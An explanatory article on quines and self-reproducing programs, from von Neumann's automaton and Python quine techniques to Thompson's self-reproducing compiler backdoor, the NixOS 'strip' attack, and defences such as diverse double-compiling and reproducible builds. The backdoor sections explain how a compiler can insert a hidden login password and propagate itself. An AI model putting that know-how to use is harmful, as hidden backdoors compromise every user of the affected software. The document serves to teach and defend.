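# Quines and Self-Reproducing Programs from von Neumann to the Present

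## How von Neumann's machine copies itself

A quine is a computer program that takes no input, reads no file and prints exactly its own source code. It is the simplest of the self-reproducing programs and machines that carry a description of themselves and use it twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy. The mathematician John von Neumann set out this technique in 1948, when he asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Programmers have since used it for puzzles, Ken Thompson used it to hide a backdoor in a compiler, and decision theorists use it to let a program reason about its own text.

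Source code is the text of a program as its programmer wrote it. An interpreter reads this text and carries it out step by step. A compiler translates it into another form, usually a processor's own instructions, which the processor can run without the compiler. The theory behind both goes back to Alan Turing, who in the 1930s defined an idealised computer with finitely many internal states that reads and writes marks on a long paper tape. Turing proved that one such machine is universal, meaning that it can do whatever any other such machine does when given a tape that describes that machine.

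### Why self-reproduction looked impossible

Von Neumann wanted to extend Turing's result to machines that build other machines. His lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, starts from two contradictory beliefs. A machine that builds another machine must contain a complete description of it, plus the apparatus to read and follow that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and complexity should fall with every generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has even increased over long periods of evolution.

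A machine that builds itself has to contain a description of itself. To be complete, that description must also describe itself, then the description of the description, and so on without end. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a later von Neumann manuscript that Arthur Burks completed and published after von Neumann's death, shows the problem with simple arithmetic. If a machine fills a rectangle of α by β cells on a grid, a description that lists the state of every cell, with commas between the entries and a few numbers for size and position, needs at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells would need a description of at least 212 cells, which cannot fit inside it.

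### The machine, step by step

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which elementary parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. A machine in the reservoir picks up parts and joins them together. Parts can also form a chain that works like a marked tape, so a description is a physical object made of the same stuff as the machine. He called such a description an "instruction" and wrote it I. The design has five pieces:

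- A is a constructor. Given the instruction for any machine, it builds that machine.
- B is a copier. Given any instruction, it makes a second one exactly like it.
- C is a controller. It makes A build the machine that I describes, then makes B copy I, puts the copy into the new machine and releases the result.
- D is A, B and C joined together.
- E is D with one particular instruction inserted, I_D, which describes D.

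Every machine that A builds has a place for an instruction, and the machine's description specifies that place. When E starts, A reads I_D and builds a new D, whose place for an instruction is empty. B copies I_D. C then inserts the copy into the new D and separates the finished machine from E. This machine is another E, because E is D with I_D inside it.

None of the pieces can reproduce itself. A builds only what a description specifies, B only duplicates chains, and C only switches the other two on and off and joins what they produce. The order of the steps matters little. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann had B go first and make two copies of the description, one of which A used up as it built.

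Von Neumann insisted that this involves no vicious circle, because the design of D is complete before anyone writes I_D, and attaching I_D to D does not change D. I_D describes D, including the place for an instruction, but not the instruction that will go there. I_D does not need to describe itself, because the offspring gets its instruction from the copier, which can duplicate a chain without a description of it. Von Neumann made the same point in Illinois in terms of a variable. He had defined A, B and C to work for any machine X, so he was free afterwards to choose an X that consists of A, B and C.

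The argument about size fails at the same point. The copier, B, has a fixed size but can copy instructions of any length, so a machine can pass on a description much larger than itself.

Von Neumann had B copy a description of the machine, rather than the machine itself, because a copier has to probe each piece of the original, and probing a working machine would set off activity elsewhere in it and change what was being inspected. A description is inert, so B can read it without this problem. He also suspected that a procedure for copying any machine directly, without a description, would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) mentions later designs, small loops in a cellular grid, that replicate by inspecting themselves. These show that a machine simple enough to read can reproduce without a stored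 description, but they do not refute von Neumann's suspicion, which concerned a copier for arbitrary machines.

### The by-product F, and mutation

With a small change to its instruction, the machine can build another machine, F, as well as reproduce. The new instruction, which von Neumann called I_(D+F), replaces I_D and describes both D and F. He called the machine that carries it E_F. E_F builds a new D, gives it a copy of I_(D+F), and also builds F. F can be anything the constructor can build. In a program, the equivalent of F is a payload, which is extra content that a self-reproducing program reproduces along with itself.

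What happens when a random change strikes E_F depends on where it strikes:

- In the body of D, the change will usually stop or derail reproduction. It is lethal.
- In the part of the instruction that describes D, the machine still produces an offspring, but a wrongly built one that is probably sterile.
- In the part of the instruction that describes F, the constructor builds some altered F′ in place of F, and everything needed for reproduction still works.

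That last change is also inherited. B copies the altered text, so every descendant carries it and builds F′ too. But damage to a finished F is not passed on, because nothing in the scheme copies from F. Von Neumann cared about inherited changes because growing crystals also reproduce themselves by any naive definition. To exclude them, he proposed requiring that a self-reproducing thing be able to pass on mutations.

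Von Neumann intended the parallel with biology. He said that the instruction I_D does roughly the work of a gene, and that B performs the basic act of reproduction, duplicating the genetic material. E_F resembles a gene that both reproduces itself and prompts the production of particular enzymes. He noted that the likeness is limited, because a real gene probably holds only general cues, whereas I_D is a complete description. Even so, as Cotler and colleagues point out, his design separated copying a description from reading it before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

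### The cellular version

The reservoir model left much vague, including force, energy and how a machine would recognise a passing part. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician, suggested using a grid of identical cells, which would be easier to treat rigorously. Von Neumann presented this version publicly at Princeton in March 1953, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, but he never finished the design. Burks worked out the missing parts for the 1966 book.

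Such a grid is now called a cellular automaton. Von Neumann's has square cells, each in one of 29 states. At every tick, the same rule gives each cell a new state based only on its own previous state and those of its four neighbours. As a table, the rule has 29⁵ entries, about 20.5 million. A machine is a pattern of states. Some cells pass pulses along in one direction, like wires, and others combine pulses. The constructor builds at a distance by sending special pulses that turn blank cells into working ones. The description is a row of cells, with a blank cell for 0 and a resting wire cell for 1.

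*Man Viewed as a Machine* (Kemeny, 1955) estimated that one machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 cells. No computer of the time could have simulated that, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the period, and making one offspring needs at least twice the space. The first implementation dates from 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) describes a simplified version, built with Renato Nobili, which adds three states to the original 29 so that signals can cross and a single cell can store a bit. The constructor scans its tape several times to find where the new tape should go, measure the tape's length, copy it bit by bit, and finally decode it in groups of five bits to build the machine. The same constructor therefore both copies and decodes the description, and a five-bit marker on the tape switches it between the two.

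The body of this machine has 6,329 cells and its tape has 145,315, so the description is much larger than the machine it describes. One replication takes about 63 billion steps, and the designers had not yet seen one finish when they published the design. In 2008, William Buckley published replicators that run under the original 29-state rule.

### How much of the copying the surroundings do

Every machine in this literature depends on its surroundings to reproduce. The reservoir supplies parts and the grid supplies a rule, and a powerful enough rule can do all the copying. In the 1950s, Nils Barricelli ran experiments on a row of squares holding whole numbers. *From Idea to Reality* recounts the earliest of them, in which the rule copied each number n into a square n places away. The numbers multiplied, although they contained no copying machinery. Von Neumann had warned that if the elementary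 parts are too capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", and he could offer only common sense as a guide to choosing them.

The size of a self-reproducing machine means little unless we know what its parts can do. In 1949 von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could build others as complex as itself. Christopher Langton later made a loop of 86 cells that replicates by a mechanism much like von Neumann's, in a grid with only eight states per cell. But the loop cannot build arbitrary machines, which von Neumann's machine was meant to do.

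Cotler and colleagues proved that a world can support a universal computer, which can run a quine, without supporting anything that reproduces itself. They constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which a small pattern, called a "head", moves along a row of cells as a Turing machine's head does and can carry out any computation. Each head leaves an arrow in every cell it departs from. A head halts at once if it runs into a cell marked by another head or if the two heads come too close to each other, in which case both halt. A head can therefore write anything on its own stretch of tape, but it can neither make another head nor make use of an existing one.

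This automaton fails even a weak test for self-replication, which requires only a bounded pattern that changes over time and gives rise to arbitrarily many copies that go through the same changes. It therefore fails every stricter test as well. Because the automaton was designed to fail, it is little evidence of how common such automata are. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, supports both universal computation and self-replication. Rule 110, a very simple one-dimensional automaton, is also universal, but whether it supports self-replicators is an open question. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does.

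A quine running in their automaton would copy its text but leave the number of heads unchanged. They argue that ordinary computers are similar. When a program replicates, the interpreter or virtual machine running it does the constructing, and the program only copies a description. In von Neumann's terms, a quine's surroundings supply the constructor, A. The quine's output does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and the quine does not produce that interpreter.

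This distinction seems right, though it is partly a matter of degree. Von Neumann's pattern builds its own constructing apparatus, but not the 29-state rule under which a special pulse turns a blank cell into a working one. Cotler and colleagues would reply that his rule is comparatively simple and general, so the constructor really is in the pattern.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, October 2026) uses networks of on-off units, each of which switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so copies can be exact. One such network, of 17,598 units, behaves as a small computer with 256 bytes of memory. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The computer's tape holds a compressed "recipe" that describes the network and the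 initial contents of its memory, including its program.

The program has 27 instructions. The first 20 decode the recipe and emit the bytes it describes, the next rewinds the tape, and the last six read the recipe again and emit it unchanged. After 1,664,939 steps the output contains the network, the memory and the recipe, which is everything needed to rebuild the original. This closely matches the 1948 scheme. The network with its memory is D, and the recipe is I_D, which describes the network and the memory but not itself. Norton proved all this in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs.

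The output at this stage is a string of bytes, which something outside the network must turn back into a running network. Norton therefore stored the little computer inside a larger fixed network, the "ring machine", which holds other networks as data and runs them. There the computer takes up 36,080 records, most of them single units. The bytes it emits while decoding go into the next bank of records, and those it emits while copying go onto the next tape. Control then passes to the new bank, which starts to run. A smaller stored network of 143 records reproduces in the same way without a general-purpose computer. The ring machine never copies itself, and Norton gives it the role that the transition rule has in von Neumann's grid.

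Both versions run the same 27 instructions, but they write the decoded bytes to different places. One writes them to an output string, where they stay until an outside process acts on them. The other writes them to a bank of records that the ring machine will run next.

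## How a program prints its own source code

Quines take their name from the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who in 1962 published a sentence that uses one text twice, much as von Neumann's machine uses its description. Its best-known form is:

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

This is a version of the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Some people had objected that the words "this sentence" refer to nothing. If we replace them with a quotation of the sentence they are meant to refer to, we get "'This sentence is false' is false". This longer sentence is about the sentence it quotes rather than itself, so the paradox is gone.

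Quine's sentence refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". It contains a seven-word phrase and describes writing that phrase with its own quotation in front. Doing this produces the whole sentence, so the sentence attributes falsehood to itself. *The Ways of Paradox* (Quine, 1976), a collection that reprints the essay, has the slightly different phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", which works the same way.

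The paradox comes from the word "falsehood", not from the self-reference. The following sentence also refers to itself, but it is true: "Has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation" has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation.

Douglas Hofstadter named the operation after Quine in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). To quine a phrase is to write it with its own quotation in front. The book also contains a self-reproducing program, built around a procedure called ENIUQ ("quine" backwards), but "quine" there refers to the operation on phrases. Programmers later began using the word for the programs themselves.

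### Why a plain print instruction fails

In the programming language Python, `print('hello')` is 14 characters long and prints five. To print those 14 characters we can write `print("print('hello')")`, but this program is 23 characters long. The word `print`, the brackets and the quotation marks add nine characters, so the output is always nine characters shorter than the program. Von Neumann faced the same regress with a description that had to describe itself.

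The way out is to store a text once and print it twice, in two different forms. This program does so:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

This program is a compact version of a quine in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes. A semicolon separates its two instructions. The first stores the 16 characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The second computes `s%s` and prints the result.

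When a `%` sign stands between a string and a value, Python treats the string as a template and fills in the value. It copies ordinary characters unchanged, but two codes have special meanings. `%r` stands for the value as a programmer would write it in source code, including its quotation marks, and `%%` stands for a single `%`. In this program `s` is both the template and the value, so Python works through the 16 characters of `s` as follows:

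| Characters in `s` | What Python produces |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` |
| `%%` | `%` |
| `s)` | `s)` |

The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the full 31-character program. Python's `print` also adds a line break at the end, so the source file must end with one too for an exact match.

The data part of this quine is the string between the quotation marks, and the code part is everything outside them. The data part spells out the code part but not itself, and uses `%r` to mark where the string goes. Similarly, von Neumann's description specified a place for an instruction but left out the instruction itself.

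The string therefore corresponds to von Neumann's description. `%r` corresponds to the copier, because it reproduces the string without interpreting it. The rest of the template-filling corresponds to the constructor, because it turns the string into the code part. The only decoding this requires is turning `%%` into `%`. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) draw nearly the same parallel for a similar program in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, with `print` as the controller. They call the two structures isomorphic, which is fair as a comparison of how each uses its description, although the program's constructor produces only text.

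### The quotation-mark problem

Without `%r`, the program would need another way to print the quotation marks around `s`. A quotation mark inside a string normally ends the string, but Python allows a programmer to write `\'` for one that does not. The backslash then appears in the source code but not in the output, so the program also has to print a backslash, which has to be written with another backslash before it.

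Programmers have several ways round this:

- They use a feature that writes strings in source-code form, as `%r` does. Python then chooses the quotation marks. If we write the quine above with double quotation marks, it prints the version with single ones. The program we wrote is then not a quine, although its output is.
- They produce the quotation mark from its character number. In Python, `chr(39)` gives a single quotation mark, so the string does not need to contain one.
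- In a language with two kinds of quotation mark, they store each kind inside a string that the other kind encloses.
- They store the data part as a list of numbers, one for each character. The code part prints the list once as numbers and once as the characters they stand for.

### The rules of 1972

Programmers were writing such programs before they had the name. Bratley and Millo (1972), in *Computer Recreations*, a column in a programming journal, asked which programming languages allow them, under the title "Self-Reproducing Programs". Hamish Dewar of Edinburgh University had written one in a language called IMP, and this encouraged the two, who worked at the University of Montreal, to try others. They set three rules:

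1. The copy must be exact, down to the last bracket and quotation mark.
2. The program may not read or write any data files, except perhaps the one that receives the copy.
3. The program may not essentially depend on how the computer represents characters or numbers internally, or on special assumptions about the compiler.

On a strict reading, the third rule forbids the trick with character numbers.

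Bratley and Millo gave programs in SNOBOL, LISP, FORTRAN and ALGOL 60. They ran the first three on the university's computer, where the SNOBOL program punched a deck of cards identical to the deck that held its source code. They could not test the ALGOL program because the local version of the language was too different.

They also had the most trouble with quotation marks in ALGOL. Its opening and closing marks are different symbols, and they found no way to print a closing mark alone with one standard set of output procedures. They switched to a set with a procedure that prints a single chosen symbol from a string.

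The LISP program works differently from the others. It defines a function that looks up its own definition in the LISP system's memory and prints it. This obeys the rule against reading files, but the system has kept the text on the program's behalf, so the program needs no separate data part. The other three share a structure that Bratley and Millo set out as a general template. In outline it is:

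```
string = '[the five lines below]'
print 'string = '
print an opening quotation mark
print string
print a closing quotation mark
print string
```

The first four print instructions recreate the top line, and the last recreates the five lines under it. The output is a text in quotation marks followed by the same text without them, which is also the form of Quine's sentence.

They dismissed some cases as trivial. In a language they called L, any string of characters is a program, and running it copies the string to the output, so every program in L reproduces itself. They noted that most computers already have an interpreter for L, the utility that copies files. Since anyone can invent such a language, they restricted the question to well-known, standardised ones.

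For a similar reason, programmers consider it cheating for a program to read its own source file. The two-word shell script `cat $0` prints the file that contains it, but it has no data part. It gets the text from the operating system and would print whatever else the file held.

In many languages, an empty file is a valid program that prints nothing, so it fits the definition of a quine. Programmers exclude it by convention because it has no instructions that could construct anything. In 1994, an empty file entered as the world's smallest self-reproducing program won a prize for "worst abuse of the rules" at a contest for obscure C programs, although an empty file is not valid C.

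### The recursion theorem

Quines do not depend on conveniences such as `%r`. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, now called the recursion theorem, which implies that every general-purpose language able to print any text has them. It holds for any program A that takes two inputs:

For any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that, when run on any input w, produces the same result as A run on R's own source code and w.

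Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a short proof, which works by running a program on its own text:

1. Given any program M, we can write a new program that does two things on input w. It runs M on M's own source code and calls the output r. Then it runs A on r and w.
2. Let F be the program that takes M's source code and outputs the source code of this new program. F only assembles text, so it always finishes.
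3. Run F on F's own source code and call the output R. By step 1, with F in place of M, R first runs F on F's source code to get r, and then runs A on r and w.
4. But the output of F on F's source code is R. So r is R's source code, and R runs A on its own source code and w.

R contains the text of F but not its own text, which it has to compute each time it runs. Fenner likewise notes that a machine spends the first part of its computation obtaining its description, although people often say, as shorthand, that the description is on its tape from the start. To get a quine from the theorem, let A be the program that outputs its first input and ignores the second.

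Moss carries out such a construction in full in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, using a tiny language with two symbols and five types of instruction. A program called *diag* takes any text x and outputs instructions for writing x, followed by x itself. Running *diag* on its own text produces a program that first writes out the text of *diag* and then runs *diag* on that text, so it outputs itself. Moss translates *diag* into English as "write the instructions to write what you see before it".

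The theorem provides a program that can compute the right description, but it does not provide anything that can build the machine described. It holds even in the automaton designed by Cotler and colleagues, where nothing can reproduce. Von Neumann's automaton is therefore not a direct consequence of the theorem, although Zhang and colleagues hold that it is, if the task is to build whatever machine a description specifies.

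### What else a program can do with its source code

The theorem allows A to be any program, so printing is only one use of the technique. In Python the general template is:

```
s='s=%r;me=s%%s;f(me)';me=s%s;f(me)
```

The first instruction stores a fixed text. The second uses it to compute the source code of the whole program and stores that under the name `me`. The third, `f(me)`, stands for whatever the programmer wants to do with the source code. The proof in the University of Waterloo notes joins three machines that do these three jobs in the same order.

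If we replace both copies of `f(me)` with `print(len(me))`, the program prints 53, its own length in characters. With `print(input()==me)` instead, it reads the user's input and prints `True` only if the input matches its own source code. Fenner sets an exercise to write a similar program that replies "That's me!" to a match. Such a program takes input, so it is not a quine, but it obtains its source code in the same way. Quining is the general name for building a program that computes its own source code without being given it. Programs that compare their own source code with an opponent's can also use quining.

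Any `%` sign in the third instruction has to appear twice inside the string. If that instruction uses a function defined elsewhere in the program, the string has to include the definition as well, or `me` will not be the complete source code.

A program that has its own source code cannot always determine what it will do. Fenner uses the theorem to prove this kind of limit. Suppose a program D could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will answer "yes". We could then write a program R that obtains its own source code, runs D on that code and the current input, and gives the opposite of the answer D predicts. D would be wrong about R, so D cannot exist.

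In another of Fenner's proofs, a program uses its own length. A program is minimal if no shorter program does the same job. If some procedure could list infinitely many minimal programs, a program R could run it until it listed a program longer than R, and then do exactly what that program does. R would then do the same job as a longer, supposedly minimal program, which is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists. It follows that no program can convert every program into its shortest equivalent.

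Fenner also takes the theorem to refute an early argument against artificial intelligence, that machines cannot act like humans because humans are self-aware and machines are not. But the theorem gives a program nothing beyond its own text, so it refutes the argument only if having that text is enough for self-awareness.

### Payloads and relays

A quine can carry a payload in a string of its own:

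```
p='any text';s='p=%r;s=%r;print(s%%(p,s))';print(s%(p,s))
```

The template now has two places to fill, one for `p` and one for `s`. The program does nothing with `p` except print it. If we change `p` to other plain text, the program will still be a quine, and every later copy will carry the new text. Programmers also call a payload like this an intron, after the stretches of a genome that cells copy but do not use to make proteins.

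What becomes of a change depends on where we make it, as with von Neumann's mutations. Python ignores anything after a `#` sign, so we can add a harmless comment to the first quine:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#a';print(s%s)#a
```

If we change only the final `a` to `b`, the next copy has `a` there again, because the program prints its code part from the string. If we change only the `a` inside the string to `b`, the next copy has `b` in both places, and so does every copy after it.

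A payload can also consist of instructions that do something when the program runs, as in Thompson's compiler backdoor. Zhang and colleagues claim that any new function in a self-reproducing program has to appear twice, once in the code and once in the description, which makes such programs fragile. This is true of the usual layout, but some quines avoid it by running their data part as code:

```
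exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')
```

Here `exec` runs the string `s` as a program. An instruction added at the start of the string will run and also appear in the next copy, although the programmer wrote it only once.

In a quine relay, a program prints a different program, usually in another language, and the chain eventually leads back to the start. This Python program prints a JavaScript program that prints the Python program:

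```
s='s=%r;print("console.log(%%r)"%%(s%%s))';print("console.log(%r)"%(s%s))
```

Only the Python program uses quining. It computes its own source code and wraps it in `console.log`, JavaScript's print instruction, and that one instruction is the whole JavaScript program. More layers of wrapping make a longer chain, and one relay passes through 128 languages before it returns to its original Ruby text.

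A multiquine is a set of programs in different languages, each of which prints itself by default and can print any of the others if the user gives a short command. Each program carries a data part for every language in the set. It uses one of these to print itself and normally just copies the rest as data.

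## How Thompson's compiler hid a backdoor that reproduces itself

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie won the 1983 Turing Award for their work on the Unix operating system. In his acceptance lecture that October, Thompson described how he had altered a C compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into Unix. The backdoor did not appear in any source code, and it survived when people recompiled the compiler. The lecture appeared in print in August 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

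### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with a self-reproducing program in C, although strictly only its output was a quine. The program had two properties he needed: another program could easily write it, and it could carry a payload of any size.

The second stage concerns information that a compiler can keep after the source code has lost it. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. C programmers write `\n` inside a string to mean a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into the right character number. In simplified form, the line that does so is:

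```
if (c == 'n') return '\n';
```

The existing compiler fills in the number, which the line leaves out, so the number passes from one executable (the compiled program that the processor runs) to the next.

Thompson then supposed that we want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The existing compiler would reject a line containing `'\v'`, because it has no number for it yet. We therefore write the number once:

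```
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

We compile this, install the result as the official compiler, and change `11` to `'\v'` in the source. The new compiler accepts the line and fills in 11. Every compiler descended from it will do the same, although the source no longer contains the number.

In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler so that when it recognised the source code of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it compiled a version that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and restored the original source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler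 with the backdoor.

### Why the last step needs a quine

The clean source still contains `'\v'`, which marks where the compiler should insert a number. It has no reference to the backdoor, so the compiler has to insert all the code for both the login backdoor and the change that reproduces it in new compilers.

If the compromised compiler inserted only the change aimed at `login` into the next compiler, that compiler would put the backdoor into `login` but would leave its own successor clean. Adding a second copy of the change for the successor to insert would only delay the problem by a generation. To last indefinitely, the inserted text has to include the code that does the inserting, and that code needs the text it inserts. Von Neumann faced the same regress with his description.

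Thompson's backdoor reproduces itself as a quine does, with one stored text that the inserting code uses twice. This technique is called quining, though the compiler is not strictly a quine because it takes input. Thompson needed it because his code inserts source text, which the compiler's executable does not otherwise contain. A virus that spreads between executables does not need quining, because it can copy its own machine code from memory or disk.

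### The original code

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, watched the recording that September and asked. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes the 99 lines of C and 20-line script he received. The oldest surviving copy has dates in June 1975. The script prepares the stored text as a list of character numbers.

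Cox ran the files on a simulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler's executable was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918, about a fifth larger. When the altered compiler compiled the clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. The two 12,918-byte files differed slightly because each contained the name of its source file, but after one more round the output was identical to the compiler that produced it. Cox had expected the backdoor to work on the compiler's internal data, and was surprised that it only adds text to the source as the compiler reads it.

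Thompson had also tried the compiler on colleagues. Accounts differ in small details, but according to Cox, a Bell Labs group known as PWB was induced to copy the compiler, which put the backdoor in the group's `login` program. The group then noticed that its compiler grew every time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug added an extra zero byte to a string each time. Cox infers that the string was the stored text, but the surviving files do not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did.

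The group eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing and ended up with a clean compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, states that the attack was never detected. The two accounts are consistent if Thompson is right that the group saw a symptom and broke the mechanism without identifying it.

The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats a rumour that the backdoor reached the company BBN, where someone used it to log in late at night as "kt". Thompson told Cox that it could not have got there. The rumoured login also does not match the code, which accepts a secret password only for accounts that already exist. According to all the reports Cox found, the compiler went no further than PWB.

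### Does reading the source help?

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document on the security of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could not remember which document. It was a 1974 review by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who pointed out that the compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in it could maintain itself through recompilation. They considered this harder than other trap doors but, in a passage Wheeler quotes, "quite practical to implement".

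Thompson concluded that we cannot trust code we did not totally create ourselves, and that no amount of source-level scrutiny will protect us. He was right that reading source code alone is not enough, because the backdoor does not appear in the clean source. Recompiling that source with the same compiler does not help either. Many compiler developers test a compiler by having it compile itself repeatedly and checking that the last two results agree. Thompson's compiler passes this test, as Cox's final comparison shows.

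The backdoor leaves evidence in the executable, which is 2,194 bytes larger than a clean copy. A user could have noticed the difference by comparing the two, but anyone with a clean copy could have avoided the backdoor by using that copy. Reading the machine code of a modern compiler is impractical, and an attacker can tamper with the tools for reading it. Wheeler reports that Thompson's demonstration also tampered with these tools, although the files Cox ran contain no code for doing so.

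Automatic detection has a theoretical limit. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself, and argued that no procedure can correctly classify every program as a virus or not. His argument has the same form as Fenner's proof that no program can predict every program's answers. If such a procedure existed, a program could run it on its own source code, then do nothing if it was classified as a virus and copy itself into other programs if it was classified as harmless, so the procedure would be wrong either way.

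This rules out a perfect detector, but a detector that gives some false alarms is still possible, and so is a proof that one particular compiler is clean. Similarly, no procedure can determine, for every pair of executables, whether they behave the same way. But checking whether two files are identical, byte for byte, is easy, and the best defence against Thompson's attack replaces the comparison of behaviour with this check.

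### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer outlined this defence in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions, and proved that it works when they hold. It needs the suspect compiler's executable, its source code, and a second compiler that can compile that source. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built by an earlier copy compiled from the same source. We then proceed as follows:

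1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The resulting executable will normally differ from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But it should behave as the source specifies.
2. Compile the same source again, using the executable from step 1 as the compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, byte for byte.

If nothing has been tampered with, the two files are the same. Programs compiled from the same source by different compilers should give the same output for the same input. Here the program is a compiler, its input is its own source code, and its output is an executable. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, the result of step 2 will lack it and the files will differ. If the suspect compiler was built from a different compiler's source, we use that source in step 1.

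Wheeler tried this method on two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one with a self-reproducing backdoor. It reproduced the clean compiler exactly and exposed the backdoor in the other. The extra material in the corrupted executable included a template of its own source code, in which the number 2000 marked the places to insert the template itself, much as `%r` does in a Python quine.

Wheeler also applied the method to version 3.0.4 of GCC, a large and widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as the second one. In the first attempts, the files did not match, for harmless reasons. One was that GCC's build process failed to recompile one of its libraries, so the finished program mixed the output of two compilers. Once Wheeler corrected this, the files matched exactly. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

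A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code. It does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. The conclusion also depends on several assumptions:

- The second compiler, and the system that runs the test, must not insert the same backdoor.
- The second compiler must interpret the source as its authors intended.
- The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
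- The files we test must be the ones we read and run.

The first is the most important, and the defender has an advantage there. The second compiler can be slow and simple because it has only one program to compile, and the defender can choose it after the attack or write it in secret. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might use. Cox adds that we don't need to know in advance which compiler is clean, because a match means that both are clean or both carry the same backdoor.

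Wheeler compares a match to proof in a court of law rather than in mathematics, because usually nobody can prove that the second compiler is free of the backdoor. Such evidence is still enough to overturn the strong form of Thompson's moral, since reading source code can protect us if we also check that the executable came from it.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file. Many builds are not, because compilers and other tools insert things like the time or a directory name into the file. Diverse double-compiling requires reproducibility, and so does checking that a downloaded program matches its published source.

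Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from thousands of packages), made this a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the project now blocks new packages that others cannot reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up, Gevers said there would be exceptions. Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, reports that 23,371 of the packages that are the same on every type of processor reproduced and 414 did not.

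Progress elsewhere is uneven. A July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases from the main public collection of Python packages. Only 15.4% of rebuilds made with one tool, and 19.1% of those made with another, were identical to the published files. When the researchers ignored differences they judged harmless, the shares rose to 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source.

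Reproducible builds alone do not protect against Thompson's attack. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) point out in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* that if everyone rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted file.

Thompson said that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, not just a compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* with `strip`, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished executables. They put one altered copy among the roughly twenty ready-made programs from which the NixOS distribution builds everything else. All the source code was unmodified, but 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that they could run from the command line in the finished system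 carried the payload. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`.

Malka and colleagues argue that diverse double-compiling misses this attack because it varies the compiler but uses the same `strip` on both sides of the comparison. This is true if we test only the compiler. Wheeler had already proposed treating everything involved in the build, even the operating system, as part of the compiler under test. That would catch a corrupted `strip`, but it requires much more source code and an independent set of tools to compile it.

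### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to leave the attacker almost nothing to corrupt. Every distribution has to start from some ready-made executables, called its seed, and the Bootstrappable Builds project tries to make seeds as small as possible. According to Malka and colleagues, GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes, from which it builds all its compilers and other build tools out of readable source code. A person can check a few hundred bytes by hand, but not a modern compiler. There would also be no ready-made copy of `strip` for an attacker to corrupt.

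The Go project uses a less drastic version of the same idea. It compiles each Go compiler with an earlier release, going back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Cox argues that this rules out a backdoor that exists only in an executable, because the current compiler never has to compile itself. The chain still begins with a C compiler, which needs its own check.

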